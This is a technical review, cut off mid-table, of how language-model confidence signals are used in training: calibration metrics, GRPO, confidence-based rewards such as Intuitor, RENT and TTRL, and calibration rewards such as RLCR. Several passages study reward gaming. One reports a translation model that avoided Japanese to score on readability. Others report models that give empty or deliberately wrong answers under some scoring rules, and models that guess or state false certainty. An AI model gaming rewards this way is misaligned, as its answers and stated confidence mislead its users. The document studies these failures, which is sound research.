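# Calibrated confidence signals in language-model training: choosing data, directing annotation and shaping rewards

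## Token-level confidence, correctness and calibration

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. These probabilities require no extra computation and look like a measure of how sure the model is, so developers have tried to train models with them, and with other estimates of how likely a token, a step or an answer is to be right. Such estimates can help choose the examples a model learns from, decide which outputs a person should check, or supply rewards finer than one score per answer. The numbers mean less than they first seem to, and whether these uses work depends on what they do mean.

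### Reading confidence off the model

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "It is Canberra", with each word a single token:

| Token written | Its probability | Alternatives | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | The 0.3, Canberra 0.2 | 1.03 |
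| is | 0.9 | 's 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Canberra | 0.8 | Sydney 0.15, Melbourne 0.05 | 0.61 |

The whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The last column shows entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is at each position. Entropy is the sum of each candidate token's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign flipped. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probabilities become more even.

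Multiplying token probabilities gives long responses low scores, even when the model is confident in each token. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.006. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives −0.34 for the Canberra answer. Exponentiating this average gives a length-normalised score of 0.71. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this type of score as one of its confidence signals. Token probability, entropy and average log-probability are all forms of raw confidence, meaning that they are computed directly from the model's output distribution without using checked answers. Self-certainty, which measures how far the distribution is from uniform, is another.

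The least confident token in the example is "It", which has no bearing on geography. The figure of 0.36 is also far below the probability that the model answers Canberra, because other sentences give the same answer. If every response opening with "It" or "The" has a 0.8 probability of answering Canberra, the total probability of that answer is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84.

### Three meanings of a correct token

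A "correct" token may be one that matches a reference text, belongs to a true claim or a valid step, or leads to a right final answer. Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating these meanings.

Pretraining optimises a model to match a reference text. The model predicts each next token, and its loss grows as the probability it gave the actual token shrinks. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to produce calibrated probabilities of a certain kind. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from its top answers would lower the training loss, and pretraining should already have made such easy improvements. Models fresh from pretraining therefore usually have next-token probabilities that match frequencies in text. On a multiple-choice question,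 where one letter is the entire answer, such a probability is close to the probability of being right, but this does not hold in open-ended writing.

A language model can spread probability over several next tokens even when its claim is true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that this spread can reflect doubt about which fact to mention next, about wording ("art" or "painting"), or about the fact itself. Only doubt about the fact itself bears on truth. In their example, a biography of Madonna, plain probability flagged a correct claim, whereas a score that filtered out doubt about topic and wording instead flagged an incorrect number of awards.

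A language model also has to divide probability among all the reasonable continuations, so a true one can get a low probability. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small model the opening "A computer is not an" and found that "airplane" got a probability of 0.0055. That completion is true, but so are a great many others. After "A computer is an", the same word got about 0.00003. "Airplane" was therefore well over a hundred times more probable where it made the sentence true, but neither number can be read as the chance that the sentence is true.

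High probabilities can mislead too, because each one is conditional on the preceding text. After a page of faulty algebra ending in "so x =", a model may assign a probability close to 1 to the number that the algebra implies. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about mathematical answers.

Whether a token leads to a correct final answer is another separate property. One can estimate the probability of success by having the model complete the text many times after that token and counting how often it gets the right answer. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, tracks this probability token by token through GPT-4o's solution to a mathematics problem. At one point the sampler drew "negative" (probability 0.31) instead of the most likely word, "product" (0.66), and this made a solution that would probably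 have failed likely to succeed.

Tokens chosen with high confidence can also be damaging. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for tokens after which the success probability drops sharply, running 64 continuations from each position tested. In Qwen3-8B, 47.9% of these tokens were the model's top choice in a nearly one-sided distribution, which implies a probability above 0.99. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was 22%. Confidence was still informative, since such near-certain tokens made up 69% and 67% of all reasoning tokens in the two models and so were under-represented among the damaging ones. But a filter that selected only uncertain tokens would have missed almost half of the damaging tokens in Qwen3-8B.

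Success probability is also different from validity. In one solution that Ko and colleagues traced, the probability of success dropped sharply twice, from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16. Neither drop occurred at the arithmetic error, and the probability rose back to 0.80 once the model wrote "But wait" and started correcting itself. The Phi-4 report describes two equally valid algebraic steps, one of which works out better for that particular model. Success probability therefore depends on both the text and the model completing it, and it changes as that model trains.

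The same ambiguity affects process reward models, which are trained to judge each step of a solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, stress the difference between a step being correct and a step that can still lead to the right answer. A common labelling recipe runs eight continuations from a step and marks the step correct if any of them succeeds, so it labels a step as correct when it has only shown that the right answer is still reachable. The success rate across continuations is also a noisy estimate, with a standard error of about 0.18 for eight continuations when the true chance of success is one half.

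### Calibration and ranking

A correctness estimate is a number from 0 to 1 intended as the probability that something is right. Estimates are calibrated if they match how often the items turn out to be right. For example, about 70% of the items given 0.7 should be right. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of items, and estimates can be calibrated on one set of questions but not on another.

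Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. Sort the N answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the number of answers n_b in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, as with the binned measure. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5.

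Here are ten invented answers, five right and five wrong. The last column stretches each confidence c to 10c − 9.

| | Confidence | After stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

Only one of the 25 pairs is in the wrong order (the right answer at 0.94 against the wrong one at 0.95), so the AUROC is 0.96. The ranking is excellent, but the confidence scores are very poor as probabilities. Average confidence is 0.946 while accuracy is 0.5, and the ECE is 0.446. The Brier score is 0.428, worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time.

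Stretching the confidence scores doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.96, while the Brier score falls to 0.106. ECE falls to 0.16 with two bins split at 0.5, but it would be 0.28 with ten bins. ECE can be misleading on small samples like this one because most of the ten bins hold a single answer, and accuracy in such a bin can only be 0 or 1.

Choosing that stretch required knowing which answers were right. Yeh and colleagues use a more realistic method, Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from confidence scores to checked outcomes. Here, "trained estimate" means any estimate fitted to such labels, as opposed to raw confidence. A fitted curve that only rises keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can improve calibration but not how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

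Confidence can also be well calibrated without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. A constant confidence of 50% has an ECE of zero on these ten items but an AUROC of 0.5, a degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination, but doesn't show which is responsible for a bad score.

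Real models can also rank answers well while being badly calibrated. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then used the average probability of its answer tokens as confidence. This measure had an AUROC of 0.72, the best of any method in their comparison, but an ECE of 0.36. The model was right 63% of the time, but its confidence was almost always close to 1 because it had usually reached an answer in its reasoning before writing it out. A version trained to state calibrated confidence had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.03.

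### Which uses need calibration

Ranking answers by confidence is enough for keeping the most promising examples. Taking the top five of the ten answers above gives four right ones and one wrong one, with or without the stretch. Ranking is also enough for sending the hundred least confident answers to a human checker, because the batch size is fixed in advance.

Calibration matters when a team uses a threshold. Suppose a team with a limited labelling budget checks only the answers with less than a 70% chance of being right. Using the original confidences, it would check none, though half of the answers are wrong, while using the stretched ones it would check seven, including all five errors. With a calibrated estimate, a team can set the cutoff from the error rate it is willing to accept, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) works out for claims in generated text.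 Otherwise it has to tune the cutoff on labelled examples, as Fadeeva and colleagues do with a validation set, which in effect calibrates the estimate only at that cutoff.

Using an estimate instead of a label as the reward requires even more of the estimate, because its size now matters for every answer. The wrong answer at 0.95 would receive almost as much reward as a verified correct one. The harm depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates, and the most common algorithm tolerates such errors in one respect but not in others.

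### Verifiable rewards and the group-relative advantage

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model being trained (the policy) answers problems that have known solutions or tests. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the reward doesn't depend on how the policy reached its answer, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation.

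Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples several complete responses (rollouts) to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, a negative one less likely. With eight rollouts of which two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) spells out, so a good opening step in a failed solution takes the same push as the blunder that sank it. That crudeness is the main reason for wanting rewards on single steps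 or tokens.

If a linearly distorted estimate a·r + b, with a positive, replaces the checked reward r, the mean becomes a·μ + b and the standard deviation becomes a·σ. Subtracting the mean cancels b and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a, so the advantage is unchanged. If the ten answers above were rollouts for one prompt, the original and the stretched confidences would produce identical updates, even though their Brier scores differ. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, which affects the cancellation noticeably only when the rewards are almost equal.) The single ranking error remains, with the wrong answer at 0.95 getting an advantage of +0.15 and the right one at 0.94 getting −0.22.

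A nonlinear distortion does not cancel, even if it keeps every rollout in its proper order. Take four rollouts and an estimator that saturates near 1:

| True chance of being right | Advantage | Saturated estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.50 | −1.71 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.97 | +0.65 |
| 0.8 | +1.34 | 0.99 | +0.75 |

The ranking is perfect, but the rollout with a 40% chance has changed sign, so training now reinforces it. This case is plausible because raw token probabilities cluster near 1 in much the same way.

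Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback. It removes scale, so a spread of 0.001 between rollouts has the same effect as a spread of 0.5. When every rollout is wrong, a checked reward produces no update, but a slightly noisy estimate produces a full-sized update in a direction determined by the noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that for groups of two, only the sign of the difference between the two rewards remains.

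The protection from linear distortion also disappears if the estimate is added to another reward before normalising, because the component that varies more then dominates the sum. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward dominated. In one sample, the trained model avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese, and scored 0.99 for readability. Some variants lack the protection by design. Dr. GRPO, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares with related methods, does not divide by σ, so stretching the estimate also stretches the update.

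Good calibration and AUROC also don't guarantee that a confidence estimate will work as a reward, because both are usually measured across many questions pooled together. For example, an estimator might track only question difficulty. It gives 0.9 to every answer on easy questions, where the policy is right 90% of the time, and 0.1 to every answer on equally common hard questions, where the policy is right 10% of the time. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.90, but it gives all rollouts for a given prompt the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. The same estimator would work well for selecting hard questions to label.

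### The views and the disputed points

Researchers have proposed quite different ways to use confidence in training. Some reward the policy for its own raw confidence, without using any labels. Others train the model to state its chance of being right and score that probability against checked answers, using proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for reporting the honest probability. More cautious proposals leave the reward unchanged and use confidence only to choose training tokens and examples, or to decide which outputs people and stronger models should label. The most ambitious proposals fit an estimator to checked outcomes and reward the policy at each step or token for raising its estimated chance of success.

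The choice between them depends on four disputed questions. Does a model's confidence track correctness closely enough to be useful? What happens to the model and the signal when training raises confidence for its own sake? Does selecting examples by uncertainty work better than selecting them at random? Does a trained estimate stay accurate once a policy is optimised against it?

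## The case for rewarding a model's own confidence

Rewarding a model for correct answers requires a way to check them. In mathematics that means worked answers from people who can solve the problems, and in programming it means test suites and a place to run them. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these costs confine reinforcement learning to a few curated subjects, and that the problem will get worse if models become more capable than the people who would have to judge them. Questions without answers cost little to collect, and if a model is right more often when it is confident, its confidence could serve as the reward on those questions.

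Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* that this premise holds only if the model is already reasonably capable. In their view, pretraining has supplied most of the ability, and the model produces both good and bad solutions to the same problem. Rewarding confidence brings out this ability by making the good solutions more frequent, without giving the model new information about the subject.

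### Origins in classification

The idea predates language models and comes from work on classifiers that had few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers assumed the boundary between two classes should run through sparse regions of the data rather than through dense clusters. A classifier is least certain near its boundary, so training it to be confident on unlabelled examples pushes the boundary out of the clusters. Grandvalet and Bengio did this in 2004 by minimising the entropy of the predictions. Lee's 2013 pseudo-labelling method trained the classifier on its own most likely class for each unlabelled example, as if that class were correct.

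A language model's confidence depends on text it wrote itself, so it can become more confident by writing something different, whereas a classifier can't alter the image it is given. Zhao and colleagues count the language model's ability to do this as an advantage, because the model may write out more of its reasoning and so have good reason to be surer of the answer.

### Six confidence rewards

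Take a response of T tokens. At position t the model has a distribution p_t over a vocabulary of V tokens, and it writes the token y_t. Researchers have used at least six rewards:

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −(1/TV) Σ_t Σ_j log(V · p_t(j)) | Tiny probabilities for most of the vocabulary |
| Negative token entropy | (1/T) Σ_t Σ_j p_t(j) log p_t(j) | Probability concentrated on a few tokens |
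| Length-normalised log-probability | (1/T) Σ_t log p_t(y_t) | Likely tokens, at any length |
| Whole-sequence probability | Π_t p_t(y_t) | Likely tokens, and few of them |
| Answer-token gap | (1/M) Σ (largest probability − second largest), over the M tokens of the answer | A clear favourite at each token of the answer |
| Agreement | 1 if the answer is the most common one among N rollouts, otherwise 0 | Reaching the same answer repeatedly |

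Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's own. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Negative entropy is the same divergence with the two distributions swapped, minus a constant. The first five rewards need only one response. Agreement needs several, and a program must be able to extract and compare their final answers, which rules out most code and free-form writing.

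These rewards can disagree. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model always writes the most likely one. Response A has six tokens, and the probabilities at each position are 0.88, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. Response B has two tokens, and the probabilities at each position are 0.70, 0.298, 0.001 and 0.001.

| Reward | Response A | Response B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | −0.50 | −0.62 | A |
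| Self-certainty | 1.06 | 2.46 | B |
| Whole-sequence probability | 0.46 | 0.49 | B |

Entropy favours A, where one token is clearly the most likely at each position. Self-certainty favours B because it averages over the whole vocabulary, and in B the model has almost ruled out half of it, even though it gives the remaining two tokens similar probabilities. In Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the two most likely tokens account for only two of the 150,000 terms in that average. Whole-sequence probability favours B because it is shorter.

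Agarwal and colleagues add up the entropies instead of averaging them, which gives −2.99 for A and −1.25 for B and reverses the preference. If A and B were the only two rollouts in a group, this change would also reverse the direction of the update.

### Intuitor

Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor. It is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the checker, and each update has four steps:

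1. The policy writes seven responses to each of 128 problems.
2. The policy's own token probabilities give each response a self-certainty score.
3. GRPO converts the seven scores for each problem into advantages.
4. GRPO updates the policy with these advantages, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the starting model.

Four responses with scores of 14, 15, 15 and 16 would get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update reinforces the last response even if all four answers are wrong.

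The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH500 contains test problems from MATH. LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting the output of a given program.

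| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, true answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO, majority votes | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor came within about three points of checked-answer training in mathematics without seeing any correct answers. It did better than checked-answer training on code, although none of these runs trained on code. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward covering the whole response, not just the final answer. They also observed that Intuitor-trained models often explained a program before writing it.

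The code result is the less robust of the two. LiveCodeBench accuracy was 9.0% with the KL penalty at a fiftieth of its usual weight and 8.1% with no penalty, which is no better than the untrained model. Intuitor's lead over GRPO on LiveCodeBench also disappeared in larger models. It scored 19.0% to GRPO's 20.0% at 7 billion parameters, and 30.0% to GRPO's 29.6% at 14 billion. On CRUXEval-O, Intuitor stayed about four points ahead at both sizes.

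Some of the improvement comes from learning to respond in the expected form. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the model returned the blank answer template both before training and after 20 updates. After 40 updates, it wrote a correct program. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K in 58 updates, without being given any answers. It is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic that way, and before training it had answered chat prompts with repetitive gibberish.

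Gains on other model families were smaller but close to those from rewarding checked answers. OLMo-2, whose training data is public, rose from 30.2% to 37.2% on MATH, against 37.4% with GRPO. Rewarding confidence may also be a useful warm-up for GRPO. One pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of GRPO brought the 3-billion-parameter model to 67.2% on MATH500, while two passes of GRPO brought it to 64.4%. Averaging the two methods' advantage estimates did not help.

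### Entropy as the reward

Agarwal and colleagues trained models to lower their entropy in two ways. The first, EM-FT, samples one response per prompt and adjusts the weights directly to reduce the entropy at each token. The second, EM-RL, samples four responses and uses negative entropy as the reward. They used 35,000 mathematics problems and 25,000 programming problems, with a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each subject. These are the average scores across five mathematics benchmarks and two coding ones:

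| Training | Labels | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL, token entropy | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |

EM-FT did this with about a thirteenth of the computation of the reinforcement learning runs. The comparison slightly favours the unlabelled methods, because the reinforcement learning runs stopped early based on validation results, which normally require some checked answers.

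Two further results fit the view that the models already had the ability. Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy during generation, without changing any weights. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 4.6% to 10.7% on the full problems of SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 9.2%. (Scores move in steps of about 1.5 points, which implies about 65 problems, so the model solved about four more.) *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trained on a single unlabelled prompt for ten updates, which is far too little material to teach a model mathematics.

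Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, compare the method to sitting an exam, where a student with no outside help reworks a problem until reasonably sure of the answer. Their version, RENT, rewards negative entropy averaged over the response. They trained six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families separately on each of five benchmarks. As a control, they also trained each model with a reward for nothing except putting the answer in the required format. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions:

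| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Format reward | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

On average, RENT raised scores by 7.5 points and the format reward raised them by 2.5, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on a confidence signal. Random rewards did as well as the format reward. The rest of the improvement is better evidence for the confidence signal, but on every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions (without their answers). On GSM8K, which has separate test questions, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models, and by more than one point only for Mistral. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can improve on a set of questions by practising them without answers, but much weaker evidence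 that the improvement carries over to new questions.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared RENT with Intuitor and majority voting on the same Qwen model. RENT averaged 57.7%, Intuitor 55.5% and majority voting 55.9%, but RENT's lead over voting came entirely from the 30 questions of AIME. Without AIME, voting averaged 65.6% and RENT 65.4%.

### Majority votes as labels

Voting applies pseudo-labelling to whole answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes 64 responses to a question and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the 64 responses. As with RENT, the training questions are the test questions.

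Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its GPQA score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME.

A model trained only on its own votes can become more accurate than its initial vote. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AMC ended up with an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of its initial 16-response vote. As the policy improves, later votes provide better labels. On MATH-500, the learning curve nearly matched that of a model trained on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, which is better evidence of general improvement than the scores on the practised questions.

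Zuo and colleagues offer another reason for the success, the "lucky hit", in which a reward is correct even though the label is wrong. Suppose the true answer is 4, and of ten responses, two answer 7, one answers 4, and seven give different wrong answers. The most common answer is 7, so 7 becomes the label. The seven other wrong answers still get a reward of 0, as they should, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. In an AIME run, the majority vote initially gave the right answer for 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

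That 92% reward accuracy does not mean that the update reinforces right answers. In the example, the two responses answering 7 get an advantage of +2, and all the others get −0.5, including the only right one. Most of the rewards are correct, but the update reinforces only wrong responses. Reward accuracy counts every response equally, whereas the update depends heavily on the few that win the vote.

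The starting scores suggest that here, too, part of the gain comes from the form of the responses. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the middle ones right before this training. Mathematical difficulty cannot explain why it did worse on the easier problems. Training cut its average response to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised its accuracy on them to 71.2%. But formatting is a less likely explanation for the gain in DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning and improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

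*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* uses a softer form of voting that doesn't require exact matches. It groups responses by meaning, and each response's reward is the share of all responses that are in its group. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

### Ranking by the answer-token gap

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence only in the part of a response that states the answer. For each question, the model generates ten responses, each starting from a different one of the ten most likely first tokens and continuing with the most likely token at every step. The method ranks the responses by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. A separate reward model learns to reproduce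 these rankings and supplies the reward for training the policy. No stage uses checked answers, so the reward is still a form of raw confidence, as estimated by the reward model.

Calibration is part of the goal here as well as accuracy. Results from the reinforcement learning version, in percent, were mixed:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
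| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7 | 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 | 88.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 | 61.1 | 25.1 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0 | 97.0 | 16.1 | 5.1 |

Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that the method improves calibration on every task, but Gemma's calibration error rose slightly on GSM8K, and the Qwen model remained badly overconfident. For Gemma, generating the ten responses and keeping the most confident one gave 89.2% on GSM8K without this training, slightly more than the trained model. The trained model is faster, though, because it needs to write only one response.

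How well confidence tracks accuracy also seems to depend on where in the response it is measured. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that entropy over the last part of a response tracked accuracy better than entropy over the first part, but that entropy over the answer tokens alone tracked it poorly.

### The shared assumption

All of these methods assume that, among several responses to the same question, the more confident or more common ones are more often right. Confidence that reflects only how hard the question is would therefore not be enough.

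For voting, the assumption has a sharp threshold. Suppose a policy always gives one of two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, a vote of 64 responses picks the right answer about 93% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the vote picks the right answer only about 4% of the time, and training then usually suppresses a right answer that the model was giving fairly often. Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that right answers are often in the minority on complex reasoning problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when such votes are reliable.

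Proponents also report failures. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy methods raised its MATH score from 40.6% to between 41.0% and 42.2%, while training with checked answers raised it to 52.0%. They also tested the methods on predicting which statements a particular person would agree with, based on that person's other statements. Accuracy began at 65.9% and never rose above 66.3%. They attribute this to the model's confidence reflecting common opinion more than the individual's. Even where the assumption holds at first, it may stop holding as training continues. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with five of these confidence rewards, and in every case performance improved early but eventually declined.

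## The case for training confidence against checked answers

Training on raw confidence does not test whether more confident answers are more often right. Developers can instead have the model state its chance of being right, check its answers, and train it until the stated chances match how often it is right. Proponents argue that a confidence signal should be trained this way before anyone relies on it.

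### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so the model has no reason to say 10% instead of 100%.

The same reward pushes raw confidence towards certainty. Suppose that for some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. A policy that gives the first answer with probability π earns 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) on average, which is highest at π = 1. Training therefore moves the probability of the first answer towards 1, even though that answer is right only 60% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts overconfidence from this reward for the same reason.

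Damani and colleagues asked two trained models who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer was Annick Bricaud. The model trained only on correctness answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence. The model trained to state calibrated confidence also made up a name, but gave it only 25% confidence, which made it possible to filter the answer out.

### Proper scoring rules

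A scoring rule sets the penalty for stating a confidence q when the outcome is c, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rule is proper if a model whose true chance of being right is p gets the lowest expected penalty by stating q = p. It is strictly proper if every other q gives a higher expected penalty.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

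and only the first term on the right depends on q. The absolute error |q − c| looks similar but is not proper. At p = 0.6, stating 0.6 has an expected error of 0.48, while stating 1.0 has an expected error of 0.40, so absolute error rewards exaggeration. The log score, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is strictly proper, but its penalty has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. It subtracts the Brier score from the usual correctness reward:

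R = c − (q − c)²

The expected reward is p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.3 chance of being right earns at most 0.09 on average.

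### When a wrong answer pays better

Not every proper scoring rule keeps that incentive to answer well. The table gives the expected reward for a model that honestly states its chance of being right:

| Reward | Chance 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Correctness minus log score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
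| Minus Brier, no correctness term | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |

If a model receives 1 for a correct answer plus the log score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at confidence 0.5, earns −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given at confidence 0, earns 0, so the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly. Raising the reward for correctness narrows the range where this happens but never removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that, to prevent this, the penalty for a right answer at any confidence q must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the correctness reward. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0.

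In experiments, an accurate model trained further on the Brier score alone ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one, with the option of giving an invalid answer. Training on correctness minus the log score led it to give the invalid answer almost every time, while RLCR reached 34.4% accuracy. On real questions, the log version did not collapse and was only slightly worse than RLCR.

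Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find the problem on ordinary datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Accuracy in percent:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
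|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
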